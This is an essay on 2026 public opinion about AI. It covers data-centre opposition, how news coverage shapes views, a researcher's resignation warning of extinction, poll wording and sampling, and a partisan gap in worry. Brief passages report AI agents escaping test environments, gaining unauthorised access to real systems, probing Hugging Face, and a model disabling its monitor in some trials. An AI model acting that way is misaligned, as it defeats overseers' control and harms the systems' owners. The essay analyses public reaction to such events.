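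Electricity bills are harder to assess. Annenberg asked about household utility costs only in spring, when 38% of respondents expected AI to affect them negatively. Pew asked about data centres and home energy costs twice, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*. The share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in a survey that ended on 9 August. Over the same period, the share who thought them bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for the quality of life of people nearby from 30% to 49%. Concern about bills was therefore part of a wider change, and people could have learned of a link between data centres and bills as easily from the news as from their own bills.

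Television campaigning came too late to explain much. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) counts 42 different broadcast advertisements about data centres from January to June and 55 in July and August. According to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers*, about 12,200 of some 15,000 airings were in July and August. Annenberg had finished interviewing by 19 July. Candidates may also have been responding to existing opposition. By a broader count in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), advertisers have spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mention data centres.

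News coverage increased at about the right time. INK's *Media trends analysis* (2026) found that coverage of data centres grew by 51% in six months, and that local coverage nearly tripled in a year. The negative share of coverage rose by more than ten percentage points. INK is a public relations agency that advises companies on this subject, so it has a reason to stress how fast coverage is growing. AllSides' *The Wall Street Journal Has a Strong Pro-Data Center Bias* (2026) also shows an increase. It lists 136 articles under the newspaper's data centre tag in 2025 and 89 in the first four months of 2026, about twice the previous year's rate. AllSides judged this coverage favourable to data centres, so more coverage did not always mean more criticism.

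In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) found that Reddit posts about data centres rose sharply from 2025, along with Google searches. Among the 798 posts they analysed, those against data centres outnumbered those in favour by 2.6 to 1. But they counted posts that only reported the rejection of a data centre as being against it, so the ratio partly measures what was in the news.

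### Whether coverage leads to opposition

Local opposition can cause coverage as well as result from it. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) studied 191 counties where a first data center project had recently appeared. By the month of the announcement, local or regional journalists had reported on the project in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and 40% of those with fewer. Residents had already taken some action in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage and 9 of the 96 without. Reporting may have alerted these residents, or their actions may have attracted reporters.

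Coverage made no visible difference to whether local governments later restricted data centres. Among counties that Miklian could follow for five months, 11 of 82 with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of 82 without. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect. Companies may choose sites partly by how much scrutiny they expect. A person interviewed by the Columbia Journalism Review was convinced that some large firms look for "news deserts", places with little or no local journalism. If so, counties with many outlets differ from counties with few in more than the news their residents receive.

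Opposition to data centres has affected policy. Local governments adopted 603 restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. More than half of the 445 counties involved had no recorded project when they first acted. On 3 November, voters in eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centres, and opponents of data centres won all of them.

Some researchers think people oppose data centres because they object to AI. In an experiment described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. They concluded that people's reactions to data centres expressed their view of the AI industry, while they judged the other facilities on their merits. Public First's head of research, Seb Wride, similarly told ITIF, in *Data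 Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, that the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general".

Annenberg's results fit this explanation poorly, because general expectations of AI did not worsen as opposition to data centres rose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* also reports that only 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60% of the frequent users opposed local data centres, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. If people opposed data centres mainly because of their views on AI, the gap in opposition should be much wider.

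A milder version of the idea is still plausible. Many people already distrusted AI in spring, and news about data centres may have directed that distrust at something local without increasing it. Data centres were also a new subject for many people. In January, a quarter of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard nothing about them, and half had heard only a little. At the Harvard talk on extinction, Kestin and Soares found that people who knew least about the arguments were the most likely to change their estimates. News about data centres may likewise have changed people's opinions because those opinions were not yet firm, whereas most people had been hearing about AI for years.

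Americans who had heard more about data centres were more critical of them. In its January survey, the Pew Research Center found that 67% of those who had heard a lot thought data centres were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. News could explain this gap, but people who already worry about their bills may also look for stories about data centres. News and conversation are still the most likely explanation for most of the rise, mainly because the alternatives look weak, but no one has traced the rise to particular coverage.

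### How a panel could link news to opinion

A better panel would record each person's news diet at every interview, ideally with software that logs the articles they open, since people remember their reading badly. Researchers would also code what local outlets published between interviews. They could then estimate

Δ*Y* = *a* + *bN* + *e*

where Δ*Y* is the change in a person's opinion, *N* is the number of relevant stories they saw, *a* is the change expected without any stories, and *e* covers everything else. The figure of interest is *b*, the extra change that goes with each story. Because the equation compares people with their own earlier answers, fixed traits such as a general dislike of technology matter less.

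Even this would not establish cause. If a developer buys the field next door, the purchase may lead a resident both to start reading about data centres and to start opposing them. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen half of the panel a free subscription to a local newspaper and later comparing the two halves' opinions.

Existing surveys of AI news use lack these features. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 American survey by Nah and colleagues, in which AI news use was correlated with both trust in AI and fear of it. A single survey cannot show whether the news use or the feelings came first. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) covers whether people hear positive or negative news about AI, but someone who dislikes AI may remember the same news as more negative.

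The panel would also need to be large. If Annenberg had given subscriptions to half of its 1,241 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about seven points, more than half of the rise in opposition to data centres. The true effect would probably be much smaller, since in Geiß's German panels, coverage explained less than 1% of the variation in how individuals changed. Cutting the margin to 3.5 points would take about 5,000 people.

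## The September 2026 resignation at Anthropic and the polls around it

Almost no survey records what its respondents read, but researchers can compare opinion before and after a sudden jump in coverage. For warnings of extinction, the best candidate for such a jump is 8 September 2026. That evening Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

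### Seven posts and a reply

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement more likely. But he warned that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

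Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply: "Jacob is correct here." He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

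According to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive ran alongside the thread, so the story did not reach the press only through social media. By the next day, Coxon had given Axios an interview and the Associated Press had sent out its own report. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* among the outlets that covered Hubinger's estimate. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

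Coverage changed some details of the warning. Coxon attributed the fear to "the people building AI", but the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) attributed it to "some working on AI development". Hubinger gave a personal estimate, but Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported him as saying that "there is a more than 10 percent chance". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) shortened "within the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years. These slips are small, but the first makes the warning milder and the other two make it stronger.

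Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Paddo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also published a plan to keep building. By the middle of the month, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

A columnist at Fortune (2026) took the danger seriously but complained that the thread was vague, with "no proof" and no examples that regulators could act on. The complaint has some force, because Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, and that he was concerned about where the pressure to race would lead. The public therefore learned one insider's judgement from his resignation, but did not learn of any hidden incident.

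### How many people it reached

Huamani reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) gave the same figure. Both reports counted views as people. X adds a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several, and the public counter does not show how many different people saw the post, how many read past the first line, or which countries they live in. Axios is a sounder source because it correctly reported the number as views, with more than 115 million by 9 September. By 13 September, paddo put the total at 169 million.

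View counts are more useful for comparing posts on the same platform. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's thread drew 169 million, about 28 times Leike's total, a gap far too large to attribute to people seeing the same post twice.

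Polls better show how many Americans heard the news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The question covered more than the resignation, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Still, the story had clearly spread beyond those who follow AI researchers. Coxon's message reached the *Fortune* columnist's group chat with reporters who do not cover technology, where an arts and culture reporter asked for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse".

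### Why a resignation can carry further than a report

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while some serious ones cause little. They described scientists, reporters, campaigners, politicians and friends as relay stations that each receive a signal about a risk, strengthen some parts of it, weaken others and pass it on. People's reactions can then have consequences of their own, such as new laws or lost sales, which also become news.

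Kasperson and colleagues thought that people respond to how much information there is about a risk, how much others dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. They also used the idea of signal value, or how much an event seems to reveal about whether anyone has the risk under control. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it had high signal value because it suggested that the operators did not understand their own reactor.

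A resignation has more of these features than a safety report does. It happens on a particular day, involves a conflict, and makes sense to anyone who has had a job. Most people can see that someone who leaves a well-paid job over a danger probably believes the danger is real, even if they couldn't say what it means for a model to switch off its monitoring program in two of 1,000 trials.

Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of them would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. This matters because many people doubt the motives behind such warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September in which about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human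 extinction believe what they say, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Drama seems to have mattered more than seniority in how much coverage a warning received. The day before Coxon's thread, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for a way to "deliberately pace" development. Neither warning became as big a story as the resignation of a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months.

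The framework explains less well why this resignation spread and earlier ones did not. Leike was a more senior researcher, also resigned over safety, and made what Lichtenberg calls a nearly identical case. If the form of the warning were enough, Leike's post should have spread about as widely. The framework lists features that can amplify a signal without weighting them, so almost any outcome fits it afterwards.

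Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centres had prepared the public to distrust AI companies. He also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. The claim may be true or false, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right. A cascade can also start for trivial reasons, such as which large accounts shared a post first.

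Hubinger's reply is at least as good an explanation. When an employee resigns in protest, the company usually denies the charge, and reporters print the denial beside it. This time, a serving head of research publicly agreed within a day and gave a number that fit in a headline. The summer's incidents had also given people something concrete to connect with the warning. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, because there is only one very large story and a few small ones to compare.

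### A rise of three points

The Reuters/Ipsos poll provides the most direct comparison of opinion before and after the resignation. It found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. Reuters reported the result under a headline about AI anxiety reaching a new high.

Each poll questions a different sample, so the two figures would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind. The standard error of the difference measures how much. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is

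√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had about as many, the standard error of the change is √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or 1.9 percentage points. The margin of error is about twice that, 3.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of just under one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time.

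The real uncertainty is slightly larger because the formula assumes a simple random sample. For a single poll of this size, the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points, while Reuters published a margin of 3. The "highest" reading is also weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it seems. If Ipsos had asked the question once a month from March to September and opinion had not changed, the latest of the seven results would still have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

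The resignation may still have had an effect. A true rise of three points would be hard to detect with samples this small. Each poll would need about 4,100 people to give an 80% chance of detecting it. If only the 69% who had followed the news reacted to it, a three-point rise overall would mean a rise of more than four points among them.

The question also matches the warning poorly, because it is about what AI is doing to society now, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about what it might do later. Someone who read the thread could decide that AI may well end humanity by 2036 and still think its present effects are harmless. In the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, too, reading about extinction changed beliefs about catastrophe more reliably than other beliefs.

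In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The September edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 53% did. March's margin of error was 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points. A rise of more than about three points is therefore unlikely, even though the six months between the polls included the summer's escaped models as well as the resignation. The larger increase came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March.

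Other evidence points to growing worry, but it is unclear when the increase happened. YouGov published the results of an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. But if worry was higher in September than in an earlier survey, it may have risen before September. In May, YouGov (2026) had already found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Four of the five surveys that Roser compared finished before Coxon resigned, and all four found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

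### What 73% of Americans are concerned about

The month's most alarming figure came from Quinnipiac's 30 September poll, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Eleven months earlier, a YouGov survey for Yahoo News had asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and SmarterArticles reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely. Because one poll asked about concern and the other about likelihood, the 20-point gap does not show that fear of extinction rose, though someone comparing the two figures might conclude that it had.

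Quinnipiac's question measures concern, while Yahoo's measures perceived likelihood. Among 100 people, 25 might dismiss the danger of extinction, 25 might put it at 5%, and 50 might think it more likely than not. The 5% group would have good reason to be concerned but would not call extinction likely. Quinnipiac would therefore count 75 people as concerned, and Yahoo would count 50 who thought the outcome likely, even though no one had changed their mind. "Threaten" is also weaker than "destroy", and "could potentially" leaves room for almost any degree of doubt.

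The table shows how answers varied across five questions about AI or technology and human survival.

| Country and date | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Britain, December 2025 | Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% concerned |
| US, March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
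| US, 13–15 September 2026 | How great a risk there is of advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| US, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

The two highest figures come from the two questions about what AI *could* threaten. YouGov asked the British one nine months before Coxon's resignation. British and American opinion may differ, but a question worded this way could evidently produce a figure between 70% and 79% without the resignation.

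In March, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, slightly below the 43% it had found concerned about AI doing so in June 2025. The March share should have been higher, because technology includes AI as well as other dangers such as nuclear weapons. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but a likelier explanation is that the word "AI" reminds people of a danger that the word "technology" does not.

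People also don't always use such scales the way a forecaster would. In the Politico poll, 17% described the risk that AI destroys humanity as "almost certain", a far more pessimistic answer than Hubinger's. Some probably meant it, but others may have chosen the strongest answer to express dislike of AI companies or alarm at the week's news.

A middle option can change poll results as much as the wording does. In a Pew survey that Roser cites, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% called AI's impact negative, and half were unsure or gave no answer. Quinnipiac's September poll asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 53% chose harm while only 13% gave no opinion. One question was about society and the other about daily life, but much of the gap probably comes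 from people who lean towards a negative view and say so only when pressed.

Questions about slowing AI down show the same effect. Politico's poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. From these results, a campaigner could truthfully report that nearly half the country wants a pause, and an AI company that fewer than a third want to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, summarized the network's poll as showing that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

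Polls also differ in whom they reach. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers, while YouGov questions volunteers online. It did so for the Yahoo survey of 1,770 adults, which ran from 23 to 27 October 2025, according to Android Central. Roser left such volunteer panels out of the comparison because they can produce large errors. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but 3% did when Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random. An error that large is unlikely on a question about AI, where few people give joke answers, but the difference in sampling is another reason not to conclude from these two surveys that opinion changed by 20 points.

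Pollsters often write new questions when a story breaks, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder. Two days after Coxon's thread, YouGov asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. The question closely matches the news, but a question first asked after an event cannot show whether opinion changed. The same is true of Quinnipiac's question on human survival, which does not appear in its March release.

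### Other news in the same weeks

Even a clear rise in September would not have shown that Coxon caused it. That summer, as Huamani recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Reuters mentioned OpenAI's escaped agents in its report on the poll before it mentioned the resignation. Quinnipiac referred to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when it introduced its 73% figure.

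News of OpenAI's escaped models came out before the July petition, so any immediate shock from it should already be part of the 36% that Reuters/Ipsos found in August, and would not explain a further rise. But the incident stayed in the news. On 16 September, the day before the next Reuters/Ipsos interviews began, The Express Tribune carried a new report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. Pachocki's warning, chief executives' calls for slower development, the fight over data centres and the approach of the midterm elections also fell between the two polls.

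Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Coxon's thread and the summer's incidents were both about autonomous agents. Those stories may still have had an effect, since concern about agents may have grown from a lower level, but the result makes it harder to treat the 73% as a response to either one.

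A survey already under way on 8 September could separate the effect of the resignation from other influences. Suppose a pollster had interviewed 300 people a day from 5 to 12 September. The 1,200 who answered before the thread and the 1,200 who answered after it would have seen the same electricity bills and heard the same campaign speeches over the summer. If the later group was more worried, the news of those few days would be the obvious explanation. Researchers would need to check that people who answer a survey promptly resemble those who answer late. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of Coxon, Hubinger and the politicians, and samples of this size would miss an effect smaller than about four points. A third round of interviews with the Annenberg panel would also be a good test, because the second round ended less than two months before the resignation.

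### October, and the precedent of 2023

It is even harder to tell whether any rise lasted. The best American poll from the following month was by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, with 2,545 interviews between 9 and 13 October. Roser reports that 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one. The poll used a different answer scale from the Reuters/Ipsos polls of August and September, so its results cannot be added to that series. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in late October that concern centred on privacy and trust, and that half the public used AI every week.

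An earlier wave of warnings, around the May 2023 statement on extinction, suggests what to expect. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports on a question asked in Britain since 2016, in which people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who picked robots or AI had been 5% in 2016, and after the 2023 warnings it rose by ten points, far more than sampling error could explain. ChatGPT may also have contributed to the rise, since it had come out a few months before the statement and let millions of people talk to a capable machine for the first time.

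That autumn, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, and warnings of extinction returned to the front pages. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when the subject of AI came up, while 50% thought of jobs, society and everyday life. Those shares had barely changed since YouGov last asked, even though more people had come to see AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

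## How worry about AI extinction came to differ between liberals and conservatives

National averages can hide a growing gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

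### Three years of one question

YouGov asks people "how concerned, if at all," they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and counts those who answer "very" or "somewhat" as concerned. It put the question to two samples in April 2023. In the first poll, an earlier question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people. After some criticism, YouGov changed the question order for the second poll and let people say first that AI could not end humanity. In both polls, 46% were concerned, so the result does not seem to depend much on what comes before the question.

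Worry then fell for more than a year, from 43% in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) to 36% in a late 2024 YouGov figure reported by MarketingProfs. It was back up to 43% in a June survey by YouGov (2025).

| Interview dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
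| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

In 2023, Americans' concern about AI extinction differed far more by age than by politics. In the second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. The age gap had closed three years later, so the new gap between liberals and conservatives may not last either.

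### When the gap opened

Two of the polls have detailed tables that show the answers by political party. YouGov ran the first in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and the second about a year later (YouGov, 2026).

| Concerned that AI will end humanity | March 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Independents | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% | +13 |

Republicans' worry rose almost as much as Democrats'. The gap between the parties in April 2026 was four points, with a margin of error of about ten, so there may have been no gap. A slightly earlier YouGov survey, which asked about "a technology" instead of AI, found a gap of nine points (46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans).

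By September, the parties were further apart, at least on a broader question. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. That question covers every kind of risk and the figures count only the strongest answer, so the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is not directly comparable with April's four-point gap. But the two results suggest that much of the divide opened between spring and autumn 2026.

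The gap between liberals and conservatives could have begun earlier than the party figures suggest, because liberals may already have been more worried than other Democrats in April. The ideological and party groups are similar in size but don't fully overlap, since some Democrats are moderates and some liberals are independents. In a May poll of about 2,060 people, CBS News/YouGov (2026) counted 556 liberals and 602 Democrats, and 643 conservatives and 614 Republicans.

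The summary of YouGov's liberal–conservative comparison gives no interview dates, so it is unclear whether the 61% includes a reaction to Coxon's resignation on 8 September. The resignation cannot have caused the gap if the interviews took place before then, but some of the rise among liberals could be a brief response to the news if they took place in the days after.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. If YouGov questioned its usual 1,100 or so people, and the groups had the same shares as in the CBS poll, the sample included about 300 liberals and 340 conservatives, and the margin of error on the gap would be about ten points. A change in who calls themselves liberal could explain some of the 19-point rise, because each poll drew a new sample and YouGov does not list ideology among the traits it weights for. But only a very large change could explain all of it.

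### Choosing congenial news

Selective exposure, people's tendency to choose news that fits what they already believe, could create a gap in worry between liberals and conservatives. Liberals might see more warnings about extinction than conservatives do, or both groups might see the warnings equally often but in articles that treat the warnings very differently.

The first possibility has little support. In the coverage up to October 2024 that Allaham and colleagues analysed, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. The second would require a recent change in tone, because liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, when they were presumably also choosing news that suited their views.

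If selective exposure is the cause, the gap should be widest among people who get most of their news from partisan outlets and should almost vanish among those who follow no political news. The detailed YouGov tables can't be used to test this, because they split answers by age, sex, race, education, party, vote, income and region, but not by news habits. The 2024 survey of AI news use by Nah and colleagues, described earlier, can't explain the gap either, because it was conducted before the gap opened.

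Trust in news may affect worry about extinction as much as choice of news does. In early 2026, YouGov found that 64% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans trusted news organisations to use technology responsibly. YouGov did not ask whether people believe what they read, but if the answers reflect trust in journalists more generally, a Democrat and a Republican could read the same article about extinction and only the Democrat would come away worried.

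### Cues from party leaders

The political scientist John Zaller offered a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people lack the time to judge policy arguments for themselves, so they rely on cues about who supports an argument. A message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it and then accept it:

probability of change = probability of receiving the message × probability of accepting it once received

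People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know which ones come from the other side and reject those. Suppose Democratic leaders warn about AI and Republican leaders dismiss the warning. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Group | Receive the warning | Accept it if received | Become more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive liberals | 80% | 50% | 40% |
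| Attentive conservatives | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Inattentive liberals | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Inattentive conservatives | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives in worry about AI extinction is 32 points among people who follow politics closely and four points among those who don't. If leaders of both parties gave the same warning, attentive conservatives would accept it too, and the most attentive people in both groups would become the most worried.

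The figures from March 2025 to April 2026 seem more consistent with a warning that both parties accepted. Democrats and Republicans became more worried, while independents, who tend to follow politics less, did not. Republicans' worry rose by 13 points even though President Trump was in office throughout and strongly favoured AI, which would be surprising if they took their views on extinction from him. In a March NBC News report carried by the Greek Courier (2026), Trump dismissed fears about jobs by comparing AI with the internet and saying "you end up, if you're smart, doing great". The report described clearing the way for AI as a key priority for the administration.

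Perhaps they had no clear cue to follow, because Trump was talking about jobs and economic competition. Voters did not see AI as either party's issue. In the NBC poll, 20% thought Republicans handled it better and 19% chose Democrats, while 33% thought neither party handled it well and 24% thought the two parties were about the same.

The September figures fit Zaller's account better, since Democrats were the most likely to call AI's risks very serious, followed by independents and then Republicans. By then, the midterm campaign was under way and Democratic senators were calling for new rules. Republican leaders did not send a uniform opposing message, though, because Senator Ted Cruz had also called the risk frightening. Such mixed messages might leave conservatives' worry unchanged, and YouGov found that it changed little.

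Conservatives can also become worried when the messenger or the evidence changes. In the July and August focus groups run by Engagious, a real incident persuaded them, although AI executives' warnings had not. This suggests that they rejected the source of the warnings more than the idea that AI could be dangerous.

### Distrust of technology companies

Liberals who distrust the Trump administration may have come to distrust AI companies as its allies. If so, liberals' greater worry should extend to almost everything AI might do, not only extinction, and the gap with conservatives should have begun to open soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

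YouGov's March 2025 poll supports the first prediction for immediate harms. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be concerned that AI would worsen mental health problems (76% to 60%), reinforce bias (72% to 62%) and help criminals (80% to 72%). On extinction, the gap was only three points. Liberals' worry about extinction may have risen to match the wider unease they already felt about AI, but the companies' relationship with Trump did not immediately produce the gap over extinction.

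That wider unease extends to the government. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, 29% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. People who distrust the government have less reason to expect it to prevent a catastrophe. But if the party in power matters this much, conservatives should have been the more worried group in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. They were, but only by three points, which is weak evidence at best.

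A Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 provides stronger evidence that opinion about AI changed along party lines. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had fallen nine points since 2023, to 50%, while the Democratic share had risen from 46% to 51%. Republicans had started out more concerned, so these changes brought the parties together. If both trends had continued, they would have produced a gap like the one in September 2026. But Republicans' worry about extinction rose over the following months.

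Distrust of AI companies is also hard to reconcile with the July focus groups, where liberals found AI executives' warnings fairly convincing. But people can dislike a company and still believe it when it says its own product is dangerous.

### Differences in AI use

Frequent AI users might worry less because AI seems familiar, or more because they have seen what it can do. In March, YouGov (2026) reported that 71% of very liberal Americans had ever used AI, compared with 61% of very conservative Americans. But very conservative Americans were more likely to use it regularly (28% versus 18%).

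These differences are too small to explain the gap. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. If those figures still held and occasional users fell somewhere between them, the mix of regular users, occasional users and non-users in each group would produce a difference of less than three points between the very liberal and the very conservative, in either direction.

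The relationship between AI use and worry may have reversed since 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that frequent users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. But swapping the 63% and the 37% still gives a difference of less than three points between liberals and conservatives, because they use AI at fairly similar rates.

### Two partisan outlets in September 2026

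Two articles from the days after Coxon's resignation illustrate how readers of partisan news could receive different cues about the same subject. On 10 September, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). Six days later, the progressive site Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

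| | Townhall | Common Dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Focus of the headline | The person who gave the warning | The number of people who share the fear |
| People and organisations in the summary or tags | Coxon, Bernie Sanders, the "Democrat Party", *The Wall Street Journal* | Senator Chris Van Hollen, Bernie Sanders |
| Problem suggested | "AI fearmongering" | Industry "corruption" and corporate power |
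| Remedy suggested | Caution about the warning and the regulation that might follow | Mandatory safeguards and testing |

Townhall's headline ends with "Just Got a Lot More Complicated", which invites readers to doubt Coxon before they consider the warning. The article's tags link the resignation to Sanders, a left-wing senator, and to the Democrats. Conservatives who notice that link have a cue to discount the warning, whatever Coxon's evidence. The summary mentions the debate over regulation, and readers who think the warning is exaggerated will probably see less need for new rules.

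Common Dreams presented the danger as something most Americans already recognised. Its summary quotes Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. The 63% in the headline matches the share of people in the Politico poll who rated the risk as moderate or greater. "Fear" overstates that answer, because a person can consider a risk moderate without fearing it. The tags "big-tech" and "corporate-power" also linked the warning to a complaint about large companies that many liberals already shared.

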